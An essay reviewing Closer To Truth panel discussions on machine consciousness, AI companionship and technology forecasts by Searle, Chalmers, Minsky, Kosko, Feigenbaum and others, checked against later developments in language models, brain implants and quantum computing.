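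*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends simulated consciousness by arguing that critics who think a simulation leaves out something physical that consciousness needs should specify what it is, not merely rely on the word "simulation". The demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that nothing is missing.

Searle calls the missing ingredient the "causal powers" of the brain. In their 1997 exchange, Chalmers complained that these are just the powers to produce consciousness, which makes the claim "true, but trivial". Searle can't say which powers they are, but he considers that a question for neuroscience.

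When Kuhn asks Searle whether anyone could ever create consciousness in something other than a brain, Searle surprisingly says it is "out of the question". But a few minutes later he has no objection to an artificial dog, provided that it has the same power to cause "doggy consciousness" as a real one. In 1997 he had written that if people can build an artificial heart, they might in principle build an artificial brain.

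The most charitable reading is that Searle thinks an artificial mind is possible in principle but nobody will ever make one. He does tell Kuhn that his answer is a "factual thesis", not a philosophical proof. But he also says nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness, so it is hard to see how he could be so sure that nothing else will produce it.

### Computers as companions

Wolf thinks that a conscious computer will have to be a different kind of computer, but he never explains how it would differ. Kuhn asks him whether such a computer will ever be a better friend than his dog. Wolf says yes, and that having a better friend will make him a better person. Kuhn then asks how a computer a trillion times more powerful would compare with Wolf's wife. Wolf answers diplomatically that he and his wife will both be better companions because of what is coming.

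Searle says no PC will ever replace his dog Ludwig, because a PC would not be conscious. Kuhn reminds him that Wolf has a different kind of computer in mind. Searle replies that if anything that can add two and two counts as a computer, then people are already conscious computers of a different kind. Chalmers isn't sure that people want their pets to be that smart.

Schlitz objects to comparing people with computers at all. She says people are not machines because they are unpredictable and emotional, and can have transcendent experiences that no computer will ever have. Unpredictability is a weak reason, since the weather is unpredictable too. Her other reasons assume an answer to Kuhn's question, which is whether a computer could feel anything.

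But Schlitz also gives the most interesting answer about companions. She doesn't think computers will ever have human feelings, but she thinks they might be wonderful companions, while the others treat these as a single question. Many people now confide in chatbots without first deciding whether the chatbots are conscious, so she seems to have been right that companionship doesn't depend on whether they are.

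### A hundred years ahead

Three of the five guests mention machines in their predictions for the next hundred years. Chalmers expects computers to have minds "that aren't wholly different in kind from ours". Wolf expects "clearly intelligent artificial devices" and thinks silicon and living tissue will merge, making it harder to tell a device from a person. Schlitz predicts that computers will handle day-to-day matters, leaving people free to excel at what makes them uniquely human.

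Intelligent devices have arrived about 75 years earlier than Wolf predicted. Schlitz's division of labor looks less secure now that language models write poems as well as do chores. Chalmers's prediction is the hardest to check. If having a mind means being able to reason and converse, it came true much earlier than it had to, but if it means having experiences, nobody knows whether it has come true.

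The panel never discusses how anyone could find out whether a computer is conscious. Nobody mentions the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Searle would have rejected it. But some test would be needed to tell whether his artificial dog is conscious. In 1980 he said that people attribute minds to animals because of how they behave and because they are made of similar stuff to us, and only the first reason would apply to a dog made of silicon.

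Chalmers has a similar difficulty. In his 1995 paper he imagines a switch that would transfer part of his brain's work to a silicon circuit and back. He already knows he would report that nothing had changed. The circuit would produce that report whether or not his experience had changed, so the experiment could not convince a skeptic.

No one asks what people would owe to a conscious machine, either. If Searle's artificial dog could suffer, kicking it would be wrong. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* addresses a similar question, and its title gives the answer.

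### The argument over language models

In 2023, Chalmers thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, but he took seriously the possibility that their successors would be. This is consistent with what he told Kuhn. He had claimed only that the right internal structure would be enough to make a machine conscious, not that giving the right answers would be. Mogensen quotes a 2023 report by Butlin and colleagues, who concluded that people could realistically build conscious AI systems "in the near term" if, as Chalmers holds, the right causal relations are sufficient for consciousness.

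*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses a different kind of replacement to reach the opposite conclusion. Chalmers's chips preserve the brain's internal organization, whereas this replacement is the shortest program that gives the same outputs as the original system, whatever happens inside. If the original is conscious under a theory but the replacement isn't, the theory distinguishes between two systems that behave identically. If the verdict is the same for both, the internal details don't matter and the theory is trivial. The paper proposes continual learning as a requirement for consciousness.

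This is a serious challenge to testing a theory of consciousness by observing what a system does. It is less convincing as a disproof of machine consciousness, because a machine could have experiences that nobody had a good way to test for.

Kuhn returned to the question in "A landscape of consciousness", his 2024 survey of theories in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*. According to Closer To Truth's *meet the team* page, the expanded website now covers more than 500 theories. Kuhn told Buddha at the Gas Pump that a reviewer had asked him to remove the philosophical and theological theories. He refused, though he admitted he would have rejected the paper himself, and the journal published it uncut.

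In the same interview, Kuhn says that whether AI can be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true. He thinks people who are certain AI will be conscious are assuming **computational functionalism**, the view that the brain works by computation and that its function matters for consciousness, not its material. Kuhn tries to present every theory as sympathetically as if it were his own, so his survey can show what each would imply for machines but not which to believe.

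Kuhn also complains that nobody talks about this dependence on theory, although Searle and Chalmers had spent most of the second half of his chapter discussing it.

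## What the panelists expected computers to do

The guests on Kuhn's technology programs mostly discussed what computers would be able to do, and seldom whether computers would feel anything. Some gave dates for their predictions.

### A mind with nobody in charge

Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory for many years, wanted to explain the mind without a "self" inside giving orders. In *How Does Technology Transform Thinking?* (2003) he says the brain is really about four hundred different computers, which do different things and don't always agree. The number is rough, since later in the conversation he speaks of "a couple of hundred systems". His book *The Society of Mind* tries to explain how such a collection could behave sensibly.

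Minsky thinks emotions are switches that evolution built over five hundred million years. When a switch flips, the brain uses different resources, sees things differently and changes its goals, so the person becomes "a different computing machine". His example is a man in love who says that the woman is "unbelievably" sensitive and that he would do anything for her. Minsky takes the man to be admitting that no rational person would believe his description and that he has given up his own goals.

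He hopes that people who understand these switches will be able to choose whom to love. At present, he says, you never know whether you or "some little tiny machine in your head" is choosing what you like. But on his own theory, the little machines always do the choosing. He could reply that some of the brain's systems would gain control over others, though that isn't quite what most people mean by choosing.

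Minsky also says that nobody yet knows how to program computers to do "commonsense kinds of things, just technical things". He expects this to change in the near or far future, a prediction too vague to be proved wrong. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of this ability in 2012, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the computer must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and grammar alone doesn't explain why. By 2019 language models answered about 90 percent of these questions correctly. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that they had common sense. That denial has become harder to defend as newer models handle everyday situations that nobody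 prepared them for.

Even so, nobody learned to *program* common sense. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had been trying to since 1984 by writing down everyday facts and rules by hand. Language models picked up much of the same knowledge by learning to predict text. They don't closely resemble Minsky's society either, since he expected many different kinds of machinery. Some, such as DeepSeek-V3 (2024), contain hundreds of "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text, but the experts are networks of the same kind, and training determines what each one does.

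### Chips against brains

Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, works on fuzzy logic, a mathematics in which statements can be partly true. He also wrote *Nanotime*, a thriller in which chips begin to replace brains. In *Can We See the Near Future* (2003), he tells Kuhn to take the novel with "a big fuzzy grain of salt", but seriously predicts that chips will exceed the power of the human brain in 25 or 30 years. Kuhn's introduction also describes the chips as "outthinking" the brain, but in the discussion Kosko predicts only that they will be more powerful.

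Kosko doesn't explain his dates, but Moore's law leads to similar ones. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum tells the same panel that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, it doubles nearly 17 times in 25 years, an increase of about 100,000 times, and 20 times in 30 years, an increase of about a million. A desktop chip in 1999 could do very roughly a billion calculations a second, so the chips of 2025 to 2030 should do between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

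Whether that exceeds the brain depends on how one estimates the brain's power:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs in 1998 and scaled up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
- In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith started from the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying between 0.1 and 1 signal a second. Allowing 1 to 100 calculations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software.
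- Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to simulate a brain. They estimated 10¹⁸ for a model of neurons firing and 10²² for a detailed model of their electrical activity.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
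| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | One-twentieth of a chip |
| Carlsmith, middle figure | 10¹⁵ | Half a chip |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing only | 10¹⁸ | About 450 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed | 10²² | About 4.5 million |

Kosko's forecast was right by the first two estimates and, so far, wrong by the others. The low figures are a better test of it because he was comparing computing power, and a machine can match the brain's results without copying its workings. The brain still uses far less energy, about 20 watts compared with about 1,000 for a B200.

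Kosko's forecast about weapons has held up well. He expected better chips to make attack cheaper than defense, and the price of a cruise missile to fall from around $100,000 to $10,000 in about a decade. The $10,000 figure was too low, but Russia has attacked Ukraine with long-range Shahed drones that analysts commonly price at $20,000 to $50,000, while a single Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million.

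### From implants to "Heaven on a chip"

Kosko also thought that researchers would spend the following decade exploring whether chips and brains could interact, and they did. In 2004 surgeons implanted 96 electrodes in the brain of Matthew Nagle, a paralyzed man, who could then move a computer cursor by thinking about it. Kosko's "artificial eyes" have arrived in a limited form. In a trial published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with a tiny chip under the retina had meaningfully better vision. The chip restores only blurry sight, without color.

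Other forecasts concern a more distant future. Asked how technology will change thinking in a hundred years, Kosko says people will be smarter because they will have computers in their brains, and will later replace their brains with chips. Minsky imagines adding a module with a million electrodes, much as people buy extra memory for a computer. The implant that Neuralink first put in a person in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, and the company said in September 2025 that 12 people had received one. These implants let paralyzed people control computers, but they don't provide the added intelligence that Kosko and Minsky had in mind.

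In *Can We Imagine the Far Future* (2003), Kosko calls the brain a marvel of biology but a "fiasco" as engineering, and expects people to rebuild it "a piece at a time" until they have replaced it completely. They could then live on a chip, create worlds by thinking, and relive and edit their memories. Minds on different chips could communicate directly, without "crude verbal vibrations". He suggests they might compose a symphony together.

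Kosko's plan would carry out Chalmers's neuron replacement thought experiment, but nobody on the panel asks whether the person on the chip would still be conscious. If Searle is right, Kosko's heaven could produce cheerful reports without anyone in it being conscious. Kosko worries instead that the government running the computer might turn people off.

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, is less sure that chips will win out over biology. He notes that people are redesigning biology while machines become more lifelike, and asks whether "expanded human biology" or intelligent machines will be at the center. Stock takes part in the printed discussion, although Closer To Truth's *Can We Imagine the Far Future?* does not list him.

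### Feigenbaum's forecasts

Feigenbaum helped invent **expert systems**, programs that use specialists' knowledge, often written as rules, to solve problems such as diagnosing an infection. He makes two main predictions for artificial intelligence in 2025.

The first concerns search engines, which he says return "a ton of stuff" that people don't want. If engineers could add some real-world knowledge, a search engine could work out what people meant and return a few relevant items. He expects this to be AI's major contribution to business.

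Google did something very like this in 2012 with its Knowledge Graph, which began with 3.5 billion facts about more than 500 million people, places and things. A search for "Taj Mahal" could then distinguish the monument from the musician. Language models later took search further. Google began using one called BERT to interpret queries in 2019, and in May 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, which put a written answer above the links, to everyone in the United States. The company said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. The answers have sometimes been wrong, including one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza.

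Feigenbaum's second prediction concerns medicine. He says the main bottleneck in building expert systems is getting knowledge out of experts. He expects automatic methods to solve this, including programs that read the medical literature and extract knowledge for other programs to reason with. He adds that learning should speed up, because the more a program knows, the more easily it learns.

In 2022 Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, scored 67.6 percent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and its successor scored 86.5 percent the next year. Exam questions are much more clear-cut than real patients' cases, but doctors now use such systems at work. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI uses medical journals to answer clinical questions, said in July 2025 that more than 40 percent of US physicians used it daily.

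Feigenbaum was largely right about what computers would do, but much less so about how they would do it. He imagined one program extracting knowledge and another reasoning with it. In a language model, the same network does both, and nobody assembles a knowledge base. This solved his bottleneck in acquiring knowledge, but it lost a great advantage of expert systems, which could show a doctor the rules behind a diagnosis. A language model can give reasons too, but they may not be what produced its answer. Systems that look up and cite documents recover some of this advantage, since a doctor can check the source.

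Feigenbaum's rule for forecasting is to look in today's research laboratories for what will be common in 25 years. His examples include Vannevar Bush's "memex", a 1940s proposal that resembled the personal computer, and J. C. R. Licklider's 1962 idea of a "galactic network". The rule would have worked for language models too. In 2000, the year the series began, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text. But most laboratory ideas never come into common use, and the rule doesn't help anyone identify the ones that will.

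Kuhn introduces Feigenbaum as someone who believes machines will become "our valuable assistants". Feigenbaum never says "assistants" in the discussion, but the word fits his examples. It also fits ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But when Kuhn asks for the biggest surprise of the next 25 years, nobody mentions artificial intelligence. Feigenbaum chooses gene therapy and biological weapons.

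### Murray, Fukuyama and Kuhn on how thinking changes

Bruce Murray, a planetary scientist who had directed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks communication matters more than chips in the head. In *How Does Technology Transform Thinking?* he suggests that people will become so connected over the next century that the word "we" will change its meaning, and humanity will become "a different kind of species". The International Telecommunication Union estimated that six billion people were online in 2025, compared with roughly 400 million in 2000. Murray doesn't say how anyone would recognize the new species, and he calls his answer a guess, "not prediction".

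In *Can We See the Near Future* he predicts that most people will see the solar system through robots, because machines keep improving while human bodies stay about the same. Nobody has yet been to Mars, and in December 2025 his old laboratory used generative AI to plan drives for the Perseverance rover there.

Murray also complains that the year 3000 panel's enthusiastic talk of chips and intelligent machines sounds "kind of technocratic". He says more powerful machines will not remove the moral question of why we are here. Kuhn answers that, according to the technocrats, their world will become so powerful that it overwhelms such questions. Even if that led people to stop asking them, it wouldn't answer them.

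The political scientist Francis Fukuyama questions whether technological progress is inevitable and basically good. He says societies chose modern science four or five hundred years ago and could have organized themselves differently. People now rarely ask whether they can conquer nature, or whether doing so would give their lives the meaning they expect. But he also says technology is making everyone more alike and few cultures can resist the political and economic system it requires. If so, a society today has much less choice than his history suggests. He thinks that system has to include political democracy, but China's success in AI is strong evidence against this.

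Minsky doubts that technology has changed thinking much so far. He says people have the same brains and "immensely better" tools. Kuhn disagrees in his closing comment, calling the change "nothing less than a shift in worldview". His reasons are that information is freely available, people have less time to reflect, and one person can have the reach of an institution. He concludes that the new thinking is both creative and "volatile and turbulent".

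Those are good reasons to expect different decisions, but they don't show that people reason differently. Kuhn also leaves out artificial intelligence, although Minsky had just said that thinking would change once computers had common sense. There is now a little evidence on whether AI changes how people think. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most had trouble quoting what they had just written. The study is small, and it may show only that people think less about work they hand over.

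### Quantum computers

Chapter 12 of the 2007 book *Closer To Truth* is "Will Computers Take a Quantum Leap?" Its panelists, David DiVincenzo, Seth Lloyd and Birgitta Whaley, all work on quantum computing. According to CUNY TV's *Will Computers Take A Quantum Leap?*, Lloyd says that a quantum computer is to an ordinary computer as a laser is to a light bulb, but adds that this explains "a lot, and nothing."

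Light waves from a bulb are out of step, while those from a laser are in step, or coherent. A quantum computer similarly has to keep its parts in a delicate, coordinated state. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or **qubit**, can be in a combination of both, written as *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². Describing *n* qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers like *a* and *b*, so 300 qubits can require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

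Measuring a quantum computer gives only one result, so the machine can't try every answer and report the best one. Programmers have to arrange the calculation so that wrong answers tend to cancel out, like waves meeting out of step, and right answers reinforce each other. They know how to do this only for certain problems. At a World Economic Forum discussion summarized in Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2026), the Nobel laureate John Martinis likewise said that quantum computers could do certain calculations exponentially faster.

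Lloyd, in *Quantum-Mechanical Computers*, promised that quantum computers would do things no ordinary computer can, "if they can be constructed". Engineers have now built small ones. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Its designers showed that each increase in the number of qubits used to correct errors roughly halved the error rate, which matters because errors quickly ruin long calculations. But in May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take just under a million qubits of similar quality, running for less than a week. Quantum Computing Report's introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to "the narrowing case for quantum skepticism". The case for doubting that the machines can work does seem to be narrowing, although they are still far from everyday use. Lloyd (2016), in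 *Quantum Hanky-Panky*, thought it very likely that phones would eventually contain quantum processors for specific tasks.

Closer To Truth presents the program as being about "the next high tech", not about minds. Fred Alan Wolf had said that a conscious computer would have to be a different kind of computer, so a reader might wonder whether a quantum computer would be the right kind. Intelligence hasn't required one, since today's language models run on ordinary chips. A quantum computer also wouldn't avoid Searle's objection. It can be vastly faster, but it can't solve any problem that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with enough time and memory, so the man in the Chinese Room could work through its calculations by hand if he had enough paper and patience.
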